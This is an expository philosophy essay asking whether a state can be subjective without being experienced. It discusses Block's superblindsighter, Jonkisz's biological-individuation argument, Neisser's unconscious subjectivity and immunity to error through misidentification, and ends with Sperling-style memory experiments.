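# Subjectivity without experience: can an informational state be private to one system and yet not be felt?

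## What the question asks

In the philosophy of mind, a subjective state is roughly a state that belongs to somebody's own point of view. The usual examples are pains, tastes and visual impressions, which are all experiences, meaning that the person who has them feels something. Some philosophers and scientists think a creature could also have subjective states that are open to nobody else but in which it feels nothing. Others think a subjective state that nobody experiences is a contradiction in terms. The disagreement is partly about how minds work and partly about what "subjective" means, and it is often hard to tell which of the two an argument is about.

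The philosopher Ned Block illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary patient in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). He modelled the patient on people with blindsight, who say after damage to the visual cortex that they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet guess reliably about some of what is there. Whether they perceive it unconsciously or have very poor conscious vision is disputed, as Brogaard and Gatzia explain. A real patient guesses only when an experimenter offers a few alternatives, such as an X or an O. Block's "superblindsighter" has learned to prompt himself. Without being asked, he says that there is a horizontal line in his blind field, but that he doesn't see it. The information comes to him the way the solution to a problem can, or the way some people just know what time it is. He can compare this with sight because part of his visual field still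 works normally. He reports that there is something it is like to see an X in the working part, but nothing it is like to know about an X in the blind part.

Block offers the case only as a possibility, and he finds it striking that apparently no such people exist. If there were such a man, would his knowledge of the line be subjective? The line turns up in his thoughts and in nobody else's, which suggests that it would be. Yet by his own account the line is not visually present to him at all.

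Block grants that the man's thought about the line is an experience like any other conscious thought. He takes the state of the visual system that gives rise to the thought to be unfelt, so the question has to be about that visual state. Block's use of the word "knows" is also open to question. *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight* denies that unconscious visual information can give a blindsight patient the kind of direct knowledge that sight gives. A patient can learn that his guesses tend to be right and infer that his latest guess is probably right too, but a sighted person who sees that the lights are on needs no premises about her own reliability. If the same goes for the superblindsighter, he knows less, or knows less directly, than Block's description suggests. He would still have the visual state, and one could still ask whether it is subjective.

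### Information, experience and access

The visual state is at least an informational state, meaning a state that a system distinguishes from its other states and that affects what the system does next. A horizontal line puts the man's visual system into one state and a vertical line into another, and he says something different in each case. Even a thermostat meets this definition, since it has one state for a cold room and another for a warm one and switches the boiler on or off to match. Jakub Jonkisz (2016), in *Subjectivity*, argues that all conscious states are informational in roughly this way, because a system could not identify them unless they differed from one another from its own perspective. He also holds, as most cognitive scientists do, that many informational states are not conscious.

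Most of the later literature follows Block in distinguishing senses of "conscious". A state is phenomenally conscious, or experienced, if there is something it is like to be in it. The phrase comes from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay on what it is like to be a bat. Someone who wonders what it is like to smell honeysuckle wants to know how it is for the person smelling it, not which other smells resemble it. Marie Guillot's *I Me Mine* (2016) explains the phrase by comparing the experience of smelling honeysuckle with the sentence "honeysuckle has a sweet smell". Both are about the same bit of the world, but the sentence affects nobody merely by existing, whereas the experience makes a difference to how things are for the person who has it. Nagel also thought that human beings cannot know what it is like to be a bat, but one can use his phrase without agreeing, because there may be something it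 is like to be a bat whether or not anyone else can find out what it is.

Block admits that he cannot give a noncircular definition of phenomenal consciousness. He instead offers rough synonyms, such as "experience", and examples: seeing, hearing, smelling, tasting, having pains and, in his view, having thoughts, desires and emotions.

Block calls a state access conscious if its content is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He gives speech the least weight because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. The word "rational" excludes the prompted guesses of real blindsight patients, and Block admits that he drew the line there to suit his argument. Access also depends on what the rest of the system can do with a content, so it can change, just as Block's car is available to him now but won't be when his wife has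 taken it.

On these definitions, the superblindsighter's visual state is access conscious without being phenomenally conscious. *Superblindsight, Inverse Anton, and tweaking A-consciousness further* (2004) objects that Block is too generous about access and that "weak dispositional states" should not count. Block also describes a case of phenomenal consciousness without access. Someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. In Block's view, she experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. She might also realise at that moment that she has been *hearing* the noise. That would be awareness of a state, which means representing or knowing that one is in it. Philosophers also disagree about whether every experience involves some awareness of this kind.

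None of these definitions contains the word "subjective". Someone could accept all of them, agree with Block about the superblindsighter, and still not know whether to call the man's visual state subjective.

### Three senses of "subjective"

Often the word describes how a state can be known. Jonkisz uses it this way, for "the epistemic property of being privately or first-personally accessible". Suppose a woman silently picks a number between one and ten. Her friends can ask her which it was, and a good enough brain scanner might one day reveal it, but she knows without asking or scanning. A state with private access, in this sense, is directly available only to the system that has it. The word "directly" matters because others can still learn about the state indirectly. It is also not obvious what "available to the system" means when the system feels nothing. A year earlier, Jonkisz (2015),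 in *Consciousness*, had explained the subjective kind of consciousness as what one cognizes from the first-person perspective, with the word "experienced" in brackets after it, and it is hard to say whether a definition can leave that word out.

"Subjective" can also describe what a state represents. Block remarks that hearing a sound as coming from the left differs from hearing it as coming from the right. His point is that a difference in what a state represents often makes a difference to what it is like to be in that state. The example also shows that left and right are relative to a perceiver. If two people face each other across a table and a spoon falls beside it, one hears the clatter on her left and the other hears it on his right, and both are correct. A floor plan could show where the spoon fell without representing it as on anyone's left or right. Perspectival content, such as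 "the spoon is on my left", represents things in relation to the system that has the state. It need not be private, since an onlooker who can see where the woman is sitting can work out that the sound came from her left.

Another sense is implicit in Nagel's phrase, since what it is like is always what it is like *for* someone. Guillot takes her main illustration from the philosopher Joseph Levine, who describes looking at a red diskette case. His experience has a reddish character for him. The case is red too, but its redness is not "for" the case in any way. Philosophers call this feature of the experience for-me-ness, or subjective character. A state that has it is present to its subject and does not merely occur in it. For-me-ness is different from qualitative character, which distinguishes seeing red from seeing green. On an account by Uriah Kriegel that Guillot reports, when an experience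 of blue gives way to an experience of a trumpet, the qualitative character changes but the for-me-ness stays the same.

Guillot complains that writers on for-me-ness use many similar terms for it and so obscure the differences between several ideas. She uses "for-me-ness" for a subject's special awareness of her experience, "me-ness" for her awareness of herself in having it, and "mineness" for her awareness of the experience as her own. Block remarks that conscious states often have a "me-ishness", in that they seem to present themselves as states of me, which sounds closer to the last two. Guillot argues that for-me-ness implies neither of them, so an infant or an animal might have experiences that are for it without any sense of itself as their owner. Neisser (2015), by contrast, denies that inner awareness is the right way to characterize subjectivity at all. The looser wording "present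 to its subject" does not settle whether subjectivity involves inner awareness.

Whether the superblindsighter's visual state is subjective depends on which sense is meant. The state very probably has perspectival content, because it places the line in his blind field, which moves when his eyes do. It is less clear whether he has private access to the state. He alone has the resulting thought about the line, but he learns only what the state represents and cannot inspect the state itself. That is enough for private access if only the state's content has to be available from within, but not if the state itself does. He would also say that the line is not present to him in the way that the X in his good field is, so anyone who ties for-me-ness to what it is like will conclude that the state lacks it.

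### Knowing and existing

John Searle (2014), in *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy*, draws a distinction that cuts across these senses. He thinks that people who talk about subjectivity slide between a point about knowledge and one about existence. In the epistemic sense, which concerns knowledge, claims are subjective or objective. The claim that Van Gogh died in France is objective because the facts settle it, while the claim that he was a better painter than Gauguin is a matter of opinion. In the ontological sense, which concerns existence, things themselves are subjective or objective. Mountains and molecules would exist whatever anyone felt, but pains, tickles and itches exist only insofar as some human or animal experiences them.

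Searle uses the distinction to defend a science of consciousness. Neurobiologists had told him there could be no such science, because science is objective and consciousness is subjective. He replies that a claim about a pain can be as objective as a claim about a mountain, even though the pain would not exist if nobody felt it.

Searle calls a claim subjective if facts cannot settle it. This sense is easy to confuse with private access, which concerns who can get at a state directly. If a woman silently picks the number seven, the claim that she picked it is objective by Searle's test, because a fact settles it, even though only she has direct access to her choice.

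In his ontological sense, a subjective thing by definition exists only in being experienced, so there can be no unexperienced subjective states, and no experiment could find one. Anyone who believes in such states must mean something else by "subjective". Jonkisz, for example, calls subjectivity an epistemic property and says that he draws no ontological conclusions from it.

### Four combinations

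If "subjective" and "experienced" are at least different descriptions, a state might in principle fit both, either one alone, or neither.

| | Experienced | Not experienced |
|---|---|---|
| **Subjective** | A toothache | The superblindsighter's visual state, in some senses of "subjective" |
| **Not subjective** | An experience that is present to nobody | The temperature of a stone |

Almost everyone accepts the toothache example, except those who deny that experience exists. The stone example is nearly as uncontroversial. It is less clear that an *informational* state can be neither subjective nor experienced. Jonkisz holds that every informational state in an organism is subjective, and he quotes David Chalmers's bolder suggestion that there is experience wherever there is information.

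Experiences that are not subjective are a stranger category, though how strange depends on what "subjective" means. If it means having perspectival content, such experiences may be quite common. Searle mentions undirected anxiety, which is not about anything and so does not represent anything in relation to the anxious person. If it means for-me-ness, many philosophers find such an experience almost unintelligible, though some deny that every experience has for-me-ness. Jonkisz reports that people generally accept that all conscious states are subjective. He rejects the converse, that all subjective states are conscious, and concedes that his conclusion "remains rather unpopular".

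He concludes that some subjective states are not experienced, which is the separation claim. On the identity view, being subjective and being experienced are the same property, or at least neither can occur without the other. *Biological Agency*, an article about agency in living things, expresses the identity view: "no experience without subjectivity and, of course, no subjectivity without consciousness". This view rules out two of the four combinations, the superblindsighter's subjective state that is not experienced and the experience that is present to nobody. The separation claim affirms that the first is possible and leaves the second open.

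One clear case of a subjective state that nobody experiences would refute the identity view, but only if both sides mean the same thing by "subjective". The claim that some unfelt states are privately accessible does not by itself contradict the claim that for-me-ness and experience are the same. The two claims conflict if private access requires for-me-ness, that is, if a state can be available from within a system only when it is also present to someone there.

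## The view that all of an organism's information is subjective and only some is experienced

Jonkisz rests his case for the separation claim on three premises about information. They appear in his 2016 paper as the headings of three consecutive parts. Slightly expanded, and with the conclusion added, they read:

1. All conscious states are informational states.
2. Not all informational states are conscious.
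3. All of an organism's informational states are subjective.
4. Therefore, some subjective states are not conscious.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Suppose a dog has an informational state that is not conscious. If all the dog's informational states are subjective, then this one is subjective but not conscious. Jonkisz also believes that every conscious state is subjective, and he needs premise 1, together with premise 3, to derive that.

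Premise 2 has wide support in cognitive science, partly from experiments in which people seem to combine pieces of information without being aware of them. Premise 3 is the unusual one, and Jonkisz concedes that it is "by no means obvious".

### What "informational" and "subjective" mean

Jonkisz (2021), in *Consciousness, Subjectivity, and Gradedness*, defines an informational state as one that a system differentiates from its other states. He takes this definition from integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness is information that a system binds into a whole. Premise 1 is easy to accept on this definition.

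Jonkisz's earlier papers also include a point of view in the definition. In 2015 he described information as, roughly, any difference that a system can discern from its own intrinsic perspective. A year later he wrote that conscious states must differ from one another when viewed from the system's "internal (i.e., subjective) perspective". This wording is a problem for premise 3, because if a state counts as information only when it differs from others from a subjective perspective, then all informational states are subjective by definition, and facts about biology can't add any support. The 2021 definition avoids the problem, provided that a system can differentiate its states without already having a perspective on them, as a thermostat seems to do.

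In the 2021 paper, Jonkisz also provisionally interprets information more narrowly, as a state of an organism that has some biologically justified value or meaning for that organism. He thinks the concept of information should be biological because people have so far observed consciousness only in nature. A thermostat has informational states on the broad definition but not on the narrow one, since it isn't an organism and a cold room doesn't harm it.

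Jonkisz's account of "subjective" has changed more. In 2015 he glossed the word as "experienced", and he left open whether information is subjective only in how a system knows it or also in how it exists. By 2016 he had settled on how a system knows it, meaning that the system has private access to it. In 2021 he defined "subjective" as "availability limited to the internal perspective of a given organism-system". Being subjective can't be the same as being experienced, he writes in a footnote, or it would be circular to say that consciousness is subjective because it is available only as experienced. On his view, an unconscious subjective state is differentiated by the system and available only from within, but has no phenomenology.

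Experience was part of the explanation in 2015 but had dropped out of it by 2021. In 2016 Jonkisz claimed that informational states are *directly* accessible only from inside, which allows that other people might find out about them indirectly. The 2021 definition omits "directly" and so limits availability of any kind. He probably didn't intend a stronger claim, because the 2021 paper also accepts that an observer can study the behaviour and physiology that go with an experience.

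### How an organism's information becomes its own

To support premise 3, Jonkisz describes how an organism comes to have its particular informational states. He calls this process biological individuation, and it begins with the species. An animal can detect only what its receptors respond to and explore only the places its body can reach. A flying animal can get information that a swimming one can't. Mice hear calls too high-pitched for humans to hear, presumably because hearing them helped the ancestors of mice survive.

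Other influences produce differences within the species. Some are epigenetic, meaning they affect how genes work without changing the genetic sequence. Others are social. Jonkisz mentions that groups of the same species can differ in how they hunt, choose mates or communicate danger, so a sound that sends one group running might mean nothing to another. Each animal also has its own history, which shapes the connections in its brain and so affects how it responds to later events.

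The last stage is the animal's present situation, in which Jonkisz includes its body chemistry, location, activity and expectations. A mouse that has just eaten will respond to the smell of grain differently than it will six hours later. He quotes the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman and colleagues, who say that the brain's activity produces a pattern of responses "unique to a particular animal at that particular moment of time".

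Twins and clones provide the most direct evidence. Jonkisz cites studies that found that identical twins differ in their brains and in how their genes work, and that genetically identical mice develop individual differences. In 2015 he added that even twins raised together are never in the same place at the same time, so their senses never receive exactly the same stimuli.

All this makes it plausible that no two organisms have exactly the same informational states. But premise 3 is about privacy. In 2016 Jonkisz writes that all informational states are biologically individuated, "i.e., directly accessible only from its internal perspective", where "its" refers to the organism. In 2021 he says that being individuated means, de facto, being accessible only from the perspective of the system in question. He gives no separate argument in either paper for the step from uniqueness to privacy.

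He describes the connection more cautiously elsewhere. The 2021 paper calls individuation "most probably a necessary condition for subjectivity". Jonkisz (2016), in *Świadomość jako zindywidualizowana informacja w działaniu. Uniwersalna charakterystyka*, a Polish version of the 2015 paper, likewise calls the ability to individuate information a necessary developmental condition of subjective perspectives. But premise 3 requires individuation to be sufficient for subjectivity. If it is only necessary, an organism could individuate all of its information while only some of that information was subjective.

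### Selection and action

Jonkisz also hypothesises that subjectivity is an adaptive response to a problem he calls informational overflow, and that its basic function is selecting information. A mouse crossing a barn could in principle distinguish countless shades of grey, creaks and draughts, but if it tried to deal with them all it would be slow to notice the cat. Evolution will have favoured animals that ignore most of what they could detect and concentrate on what is likely to be useful. Individuation has this effect, because an animal's receptors exclude most of the possible information and its past successes bias it towards some of the rest.

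In his view, consciousness has a different function, which is to help the animal act. In 2021 he says more specifically that it adds flexibility. Unconscious processing is faster and uses less energy, but conscious processing combines information from different brain systems and lets an animal adjust to changing conditions. Consciousness should therefore matter less in repetitive actions. He adds that individuation may explain how subjective perspectives evolved but does not explain how consciousness emerged.

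Jonkisz cites studies of how bodily factors and expectations influence the processing of information, and he claims only that they partly support the hypothesis about selection. The studies are evidence that bodies and past experience filter information, but not that this filtering depends on privacy. A mouse's nose would screen out useless smells just as well if other mice could read its brain. Even if subjectivity and consciousness do have different functions, it doesn't follow that either can occur without the other, because one thing can have two functions, as a feather does when it keeps a bird warm and helps it fly.

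Consciousness involves selection too. On Jonkisz's 2015 account, an informational state becomes conscious when processes in the organism select it to guide the organism's current behaviour. It is probably better to think of two rounds of selection. Evolution, development and learning limit what an animal can detect, and the needs of the moment then determine which of the remaining states become conscious. A state that passes only the first round would be subjective but not experienced.

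Jonkisz summarizes his account of consciousness as "individuated information in action". He wanted a definition that would exclude photodiodes, electronic components that respond to light. Giulio Tononi, who devised integrated information theory, had accepted that even a photodiode has one bit of consciousness. Jonkisz finds that hard to believe, and he proposes two conditions. Only systems that individuate information can be conscious, and within such a system only the states selected to coordinate action are conscious. He thinks the only systems that meet the first condition are probably living things, or systems based on them, that evolved on Earth or somewhere like it.

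Uniqueness alone doesn't rule out photodiodes. Two photodiodes from the same production line are always in different places, receive slightly different light and wear out at different rates. If a difference in location helps to make twins unique, it should do the same for photodiodes. Jonkisz would be justified in excluding photodiodes because they have no history of evolution and learning, and nothing is good or bad for them, but these reasons concern the value of information to a system, not whether the information is unique.

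He finds other artificial systems harder to place. He describes the information in an ordinary computer as "rather more repeatable than individuated", but says that artificial neural networks learn and adapt somewhat as brains do. In 2015 he doubted that such networks individuated information, because people had designed them to simulate particular human or animal actions and they had not evolved to survive in an environment. But he saw no fundamental reason why an artificial system could never do so. In 2021 he accepted that any artificial system that uses individuated information in action must be conscious at least to some extent.

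The phrase "individuated information in action" creates a difficulty for the separation claim. If every individuated state that an organism uses in action is conscious, then the only subjective states that can be unconscious are those it doesn't use, and there may not be many of them. In Jonkisz's example of walking up a hill, the walker's body uses information about balance that he doesn't notice and couldn't report. Jonkisz counts this as a rudimentary form of consciousness, because "if our body 'knows,' then we know", though most people would call the information unconscious.

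He anticipates the objection that there is nothing it is like to have such information. He replies that subjectivity is what matters here, and that the information is subjective because it is individuated. He could say this in 2015, but it doesn't fit well with what he argued a year later. If a state can be subjective without being conscious, showing that the information about balance is subjective doesn't show that the walker feels anything.

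Block's superblindsighter raises the same problem. He uses the information about the line when he reports it, so on the 2015 account his visual state should be conscious, yet he says that he doesn't see the line. In 2021 Jonkisz proposed, more cautiously, that the states that reach consciousness are most likely those that are "functionally the most useful in action at a given moment", which allows an animal to make some use of a state that remains unconscious. He also raised the counterargument that not every case of individuated information in action need be conscious. He thought this would be hard to answer without more precise notions of information, individuation and action, and left it to further research.

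His 2021 discussion of real blindsight is similarly tentative. A patient's visual information is clearly of some use, because it helps him guess correctly and walk round obstacles, but the quality of his visual experience is very low or zero. Jonkisz thinks that a state with no experienced quality is intuitively not conscious, but that this is difficult to justify. If such a state isn't conscious, blindsight may be an example of what he is looking for, but it would also show that "individuated information in action" isn't sufficient for consciousness.

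### Two cloned mice

Whether such a state would be subjective still depends on premise 3. A thought experiment shows why privacy cannot be inferred from uniqueness. An experimenter clones two mice and raises them in identical cages. Whenever she releases a smell of lemon, she gives one mouse food and the other a mild electric shock. After a few weeks, the first mouse runs to its bowl when it smells lemon and the second freezes.

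Individuation describes this case well. The mice have the same genes, but their training has given the same odour a different meaning for each, so each mouse has a lemon state that the other lacks.

The experimenter, however, might be able to identify both states. She could watch what the mice do, or record their brain activity and learn which patterns precede running and which precede freezing. She also designed the training, so she knew in advance what lemon would come to mean to each mouse. Each state may therefore be unique to one mouse without being private to it, just as a fingerprint is unique but can be copied.

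Nor does privacy require uniqueness. If two mice were identical down to the last molecule and lived in identical surroundings, neither would have a unique state. But if mice have private access to their states at all, these two would have it, since each would still be in its own states and not in the other's. Jonkisz would surely be right to reply that no such pair will ever exist, but the example still shows that uniqueness isn't what makes a mouse's states private.

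A better reply for Jonkisz is that he never denied that the experimenter can find out about the mice. In 2015 he described informational states, whether conscious or not, as "dually accessible". The system discerns them from inside, and an observer could in principle see them as brain activity or behaviour. In 2021 he explained that the contrast between subjective and objective concerns the form of access. The experimenter has to learn about the mouse's state by recording and inference, while the state leads the mouse to the bowl without either.

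On this reply, the training does help to explain why the mouse's access is special. The experimenter can write down that lemon means food, but to have the information as the mouse has it, she would need a body shaped in the same way by the same experiences. Jonkisz writes that "no other body could ever 'know' anything in exactly the same way". Similarly, I may learn everything about how you ride a bicycle and still not be able to ride one as you do.

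Jonkisz also thinks that people who complain that science will never tell them what it is like to see colour are making a category error, because a description of an experience can't produce the experience in its readers. That is plausible, but it is true of descriptions in general. A complete account of the mouse's lemon state wouldn't put its readers into that state, just as a complete account of a rainstorm wouldn't produce rain. Rainstorms aren't subjective, so a description's failure to produce a state doesn't show that the state is subjective.

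### Thermostats and kidneys

The argument now depends heavily on what "directly" means. A system might have direct access to a state simply by being in it and undergoing its effects. Premise 3 is then true but trivial, because any object with states has direct access to them in this sense. A thermostat, for example, has direct access to its own state because that state switches on the boiler when the room is cold, whereas everyone else has to look at the dial.

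Jonkisz can exclude the thermostat with his narrower notion of information, since nothing has biological value for a thermostat. This changes which states premise 3 is about, but it doesn't make direct access any more substantial for the states that remain.

A kidney passes the biological test. When blood pressure in the kidney falls, it releases renin, an enzyme that starts a chain of reactions that raises the pressure again. The kidney has one state for low pressure and another for normal pressure. Evolution shaped this mechanism, and the person's health depends on it. If *all* of an organism's informational states are subjective, the kidney's low-pressure state seems to be subjective too.

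Jonkisz might accept this, since he says that we are our bodies and treats unnoticed information about balance as something the walker knows. But it is hard to see how the kidney's state is available to the woman from within. If anything has direct access to that state, the kidney does. The woman can't take it into account when deciding what to do, and she learns about it from a medical test, as her doctor does.

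Jonkisz could instead require that a state be available to the organism as a whole, for example by helping to guide its behaviour. This would exclude the kidney's state, include the trained mouse's lemon state, and give "directly available" some real meaning. But premise 3 would no longer cover every informational state. Some brain states may affect only the next stage of processing, much as the kidney's state affects only the circulation, so Jonkisz would have to show case by case which unconscious states are available to the whole animal. The separation claim could still hold, because it needs only one subjective state that is not conscious. But he would have to find such a state, because the general argument from individuation would no longer guarantee that one exists.

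Direct access is easiest to understand in the case of experience. Jonkisz, Wierzchoń and Binder (2017), in *Four-Dimensional Graded Consciousness*, say that *conscious experiences* are individuated relative to a subject's perspective, and so unique in how they appear or feel. In the study of consciousness, "individuated" has also acquired a narrower sense, in which information is individuated when only the person who consciously experiences it can know directly what it means for her. A doctor can measure a frightened woman's pulse and listen to her description, but he doesn't know from this what her fear is like for her.

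Here "directly" is not trivial, because the woman feels something in addition to having a state that affects her. But this kind of individuation can't support the separation claim, since unconscious information doesn't mean anything to anyone in this way. When Jonkisz applies "individuated" to all of an organism's information, he has to mean something weaker, and the privacy that seems obvious in the case of fear doesn't automatically carry over. He needs a form of access that is more than the kidney has but less than the frightened woman has. The lemon state's role in sending the whole mouse to its bowl is a reasonable candidate, and that role can be described without settling whether the mouse feels anything when it smells lemon.

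## The view that a state can be for me without my being aware of it

Jonkisz starts from private access, while the philosopher Joseph Neisser starts from for-me-ness. In *The Science of Subjectivity* (2015), Neisser says he thinks a state can be for someone who doesn't know she is in it. He had already argued for this in a 2006 article, *Unconscious Subjectivity*, and one chapter of the book has the same title.

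Suppose a woman is angry with her sister. She forgets to return her sister's calls and hears criticism in harmless remarks, but when a friend asks, she sincerely says that nothing is wrong. Most people would accept that she is angry without realising it. Unlike her white blood cell count, the anger also seems to belong to her point of view, because it concerns how her sister has treated *her*. On Neisser's view, the anger can be subjective all along, so if she later realises that she is angry, she becomes aware of a state that was already for her.

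He therefore distinguishes a state's subjectivity from the subject's awareness of it, which many philosophers conflate. Whether a state is subjective depends on how it refers to its subject. Awareness of the state is a further, metacognitive condition that requires the subject to represent her own mental state. In his terminology, a subjective state without this awareness is unconscious.

In *Subjectivity and reference* (2015), another chapter of the book, Neisser compares subjectivity to an "unknown unknown", because scientists have little more than the word to work with and can't tell what would count as explaining it. He blames part of the difficulty on the idea that subjectivity is an inner awareness of qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Levine, who holds that idea, argued that such awareness is paradoxical, and that the hardest part of explaining consciousness is explaining how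 anything like a subjective point of view could arise. Neisser replies that the problem of the first-person point of view is separate from that of qualia. If so, someone might explain the first-person point of view and still have no idea how to explain qualia.

### Why nobody asks whose headache it is

Neisser draws on Sydney Shoemaker and Gareth Evans for his account of how a state refers to its subject. *Immunity to Error and Subjectivity* (Howell, 2007) introduces their idea with the example of an aeroplane passenger who notices a bad smell and judges that it comes from the man in front of him. The passenger may be right that somebody smells but wrong about who. By contrast, a woman who judges that she has a headache might be misdescribing what she feels, but she can't know from feeling it that somebody has a headache and still wonder who.

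Shoemaker defined error through misidentification in 1968. A judgment that *a* is F is open to this error if the person making it could know that some particular thing is F and be wrong only because she mistakes that thing for *a*. The judgment "I have a headache", made in the usual way, is immune to this error, though the person making it can still be wrong about whether what she has is a headache.

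Shoemaker credited the idea to Wittgenstein, who wrote that it would be nonsensical to ask people in pain whether they are sure they are the ones in pain. Wiseman (2019), in *The Misidentification of Immunity to Error through Misidentification*, denies that Wittgenstein's work contains any such thesis. Neisser's argument relies on the idea but not on who had it first.

The same judgment can be immune or not, depending on how someone arrives at it. If a man judges that he is wearing a watch because he feels the strap, he can't be wrong about whose wrist it is on, although it might be a bracelet. If he judges this by glancing down in a crowded train, he might be looking at somebody else's arm. Shoemaker thought that some psychological judgments are immune however one makes them, and that these explain what makes a property psychological. Evans extended the immunity to judgments about the body.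 Someone who feels that her legs are crossed, or that the wind is blowing through her hair, doesn't need to work out whose legs or hair she is feeling. Evans concluded that people think of themselves from the first-person perspective as physical things and not only as minds.

Evans also explained the immunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* illustrates his explanation with a weasel. Someone who sees a weasel nearby is disposed to think "there is a weasel here" without first establishing which place is here. In the same way, a headache disposes her to think "I have a headache" without first identifying the person with the headache as herself. Such a thought is identification-free, so she can't misidentify the person who has the headache.

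Shoemaker gave another argument that some self-reference must work like this. Suppose a man sees a figure in a green coat on a shop's security monitor and recognises himself because he knows he is wearing one. If he could know what he is wearing only by identifying someone as himself, he would need another piece of self-knowledge to make that identification, and so on without end. He must therefore know something about himself without first identifying anyone as himself.

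### From judgments to unconscious states

Neisser makes identification-free self-reference the mark of subjectivity. This kind of self-reference doesn't require people to observe themselves, so it allows a state to be for someone without her being aware of it. That would be impossible if a state were for her only once she had inspected it and found that it was hers. A frightened toddler's fear, for example, is about him from the start. He doesn't notice that somebody is in danger and then work out that it is him, and he may not yet have the concept of fear that he would need to think that he is afraid.

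This idea is hard to extend to unconscious states. Shoemaker and Evans were discussing judgments and thoughts, but the angry woman does not judge that she is angry and would deny it. So Neisser has to find the mark in the state itself, or in the information it carries, rather than in anything she thinks about it.

One way to do this is to look at where the immunity comes from. Howell quotes John Campbell's explanation that people have ways of finding out about the world that are "dedicated" to one object. Proprioception, the sense of how one's limbs are arranged, tells a man only about his own body, so he can be wrong about whether his legs are crossed but not about whose legs they are. Information can be dedicated to one person even if she never uses it in a judgment, so an unconscious state could in principle have this feature.

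The kidney's low-pressure state also carries dedicated information, since it is about one woman's blood pressure and nobody else's. If dedicated information is enough for subjectivity, Neisser's account, like Jonkisz's, has the unwanted result that this kidney state is subjective.

Howell argues that immunity to misidentification is neither necessary nor sufficient for a first-personal judgment. He imagines that whenever he closes his eyes tightly he sees what his brother Lewis sees, with a red tinge when, and only when, Lewis is looking at him. Using this "Bro-sight", he can judge that he is wearing an orange tie. The judgment is immune to misidentification because, by definition, the tinge never appears when Lewis is looking at someone else. But it is no more first-personal than a judgment he makes by looking in a mirror. Judgments about other things can also be immune. A visitor to an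 aquarium who says "that is a blowfish" may be wrong about the species, but she can't know from what she sees that something is a blowfish and be wrong only about whether it is that one.

Neisser can answer part of this by insisting on *identification-free self-reference* instead of immunity. The judgment about the blowfish isn't about the visitor, so it isn't self-reference. In Bro-sight, Howell sees a man among other objects and relies on the red tinge to recognize the man as himself. That looks like identification, although it never fails. Howell thinks his arguments also count against identification-freedom, but his example seems to be a stronger objection to immunity.

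The kidney is harder to exclude on these grounds, because it doesn't identify anyone. Neisser would have to say that it doesn't refer to anyone either. The woman's anger makes her take her sister's remarks to be about her, and it affects what she decides to do. The kidney's state doesn't influence how she interprets things in this way. Requiring a state to have this sort of influence resembles the suggestion that Jonkisz should count only states available to the whole organism, and it would help Neisser as much as that suggestion helps Jonkisz.

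Howell's other objection concerns pain, the case that gives the whole idea much of its appeal. Suppose a dentist tells a patient that she can't have a toothache, because her tooth no longer has a nerve, and that she must be thinking of somebody else's tooth. This is baffling, and Howell thinks that is because she can reply that she undeniably felt something painful. On his account, she can be sure *who* has the toothache because she is already sure that she has a painful sensation. If that is right, identification-free judgments about pain get their special status from conscious feeling. It isn't obvious that judgments about states the subject is unaware of could have a similar status, since the angry woman, for example, can't reply to her friend that she undeniably felt angry.

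But Howell is explaining what justifies a judgment, and a state can refer to someone even if she can't justify anything. A man absorbed in a film uncrosses his legs when one gets uncomfortable. Whatever information guides the movement is about his own legs, and he needs no premise about whose legs they are. So the toothache is a less helpful model for Neisser than it first appears, though he can use the idea of identification-free reference without it.

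The psychological theory in *Consciousness, the Unconscious, and the Self* (2022) appears to contradict Evans, but the two views disagree mainly about which kind of self-reference should be called "subjectivity". On this theory, a state is conscious only if working memory links it to a mental representation of the self, such as the self as agent or experiencer, and unconscious mental life lacks exactly this self-reference. Such a link connects two items, the state and a representation of oneself. Evans requires less, since a "here"-thought about a weasel needs no separate representation of the thinker's location. The woman's anger could lack the link and still concern her without identification.

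### Two kinds of unconscious state

Neisser also contrasts the cognitive unconscious with the psychoanalytic unconscious. The cognitive unconscious is processing that occurs in a person but isn't her attitude to anything. When she listens to a sentence, her brain works out where one word ends and the next begins. When she looks at a table, her brain calculates its distance from the small differences between the images in her two eyes. She can learn about these processes from a textbook, but reflection would never lead her to say, "So that's what I was thinking."

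The psychoanalytic unconscious contains wishes, fears and resentments much like conscious ones. Freud thought his patients had such states about themselves and their families, and could come to acknowledge them during treatment. Neisser's unconscious subjective states are of this sort. One can accept the contrast without believing in repression or anything else peculiar to Freud, since the woman may have failed to notice her anger simply because she was busy.

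This gives Neisser a reason to exclude the kidney, which has no attitudes to acknowledge, but it also limits the evidence he can use. In some experiments, a word that people fail to see speeds up their response to the next word. These experiments are evidence for unconscious processing, but that processing may belong entirely to the cognitive unconscious. Unconscious emotion would be better evidence, but psychologists disagree about whether their experiments have found it.

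The superblindsighter's visual state is difficult to classify. He uses the information it carries, but he has no unrecognised attitude to the line, and in this respect his state looks more like the calculation of distance than like the anger. If only the psychoanalytic kind of state is subjective, his probably isn't.

### Block's evidence under a different description

Neisser finds further support in Block's cases of phenomenal consciousness without access, such as the woman who hears a drill for some time before she notices it. He redescribes her state as subjective but unconscious, because it is for her before she is aware of it.

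Block's later evidence for such states comes from what he calls the mesh argument, in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007). It starts from an experiment George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling showed people a grid of letters, for example three rows of four, for about a twentieth of a second. They typically said they had seen all or nearly all of the letters, but they could name only about four. When he instead played a high, medium or low tone just after the grid disappeared, to indicate the top, middle or bottom row, they could name about three of the four letters in that row. They didn't know in advance which row he would choose, so they must briefly have had information about roughly nine of the twelve letters. If the tone came a second late, most of the advantage was gone.

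Rogier Landman, Henk Spekreijse and Victor Lamme published a related experiment in 2003. They showed people a ring of eight rectangles, some upright and some on their sides, for half a second. After a blank interval the ring came back, and people had to say whether one rectangle had changed orientation. If a pointer to that rectangle appeared only with the second ring, they performed as though they had kept track of about four rectangles. If it appeared during the blank interval, even a second and a half after the first ring vanished, they performed as though they had kept track of six or seven.

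Block takes the figure of about four to reflect the capacity of working memory, which holds information ready for reasoning and report. Until the pointer or tone arrives, people retain more information than working memory can hold. They also say they saw all the items, so Block concludes that they experience more than they can access at any one time.

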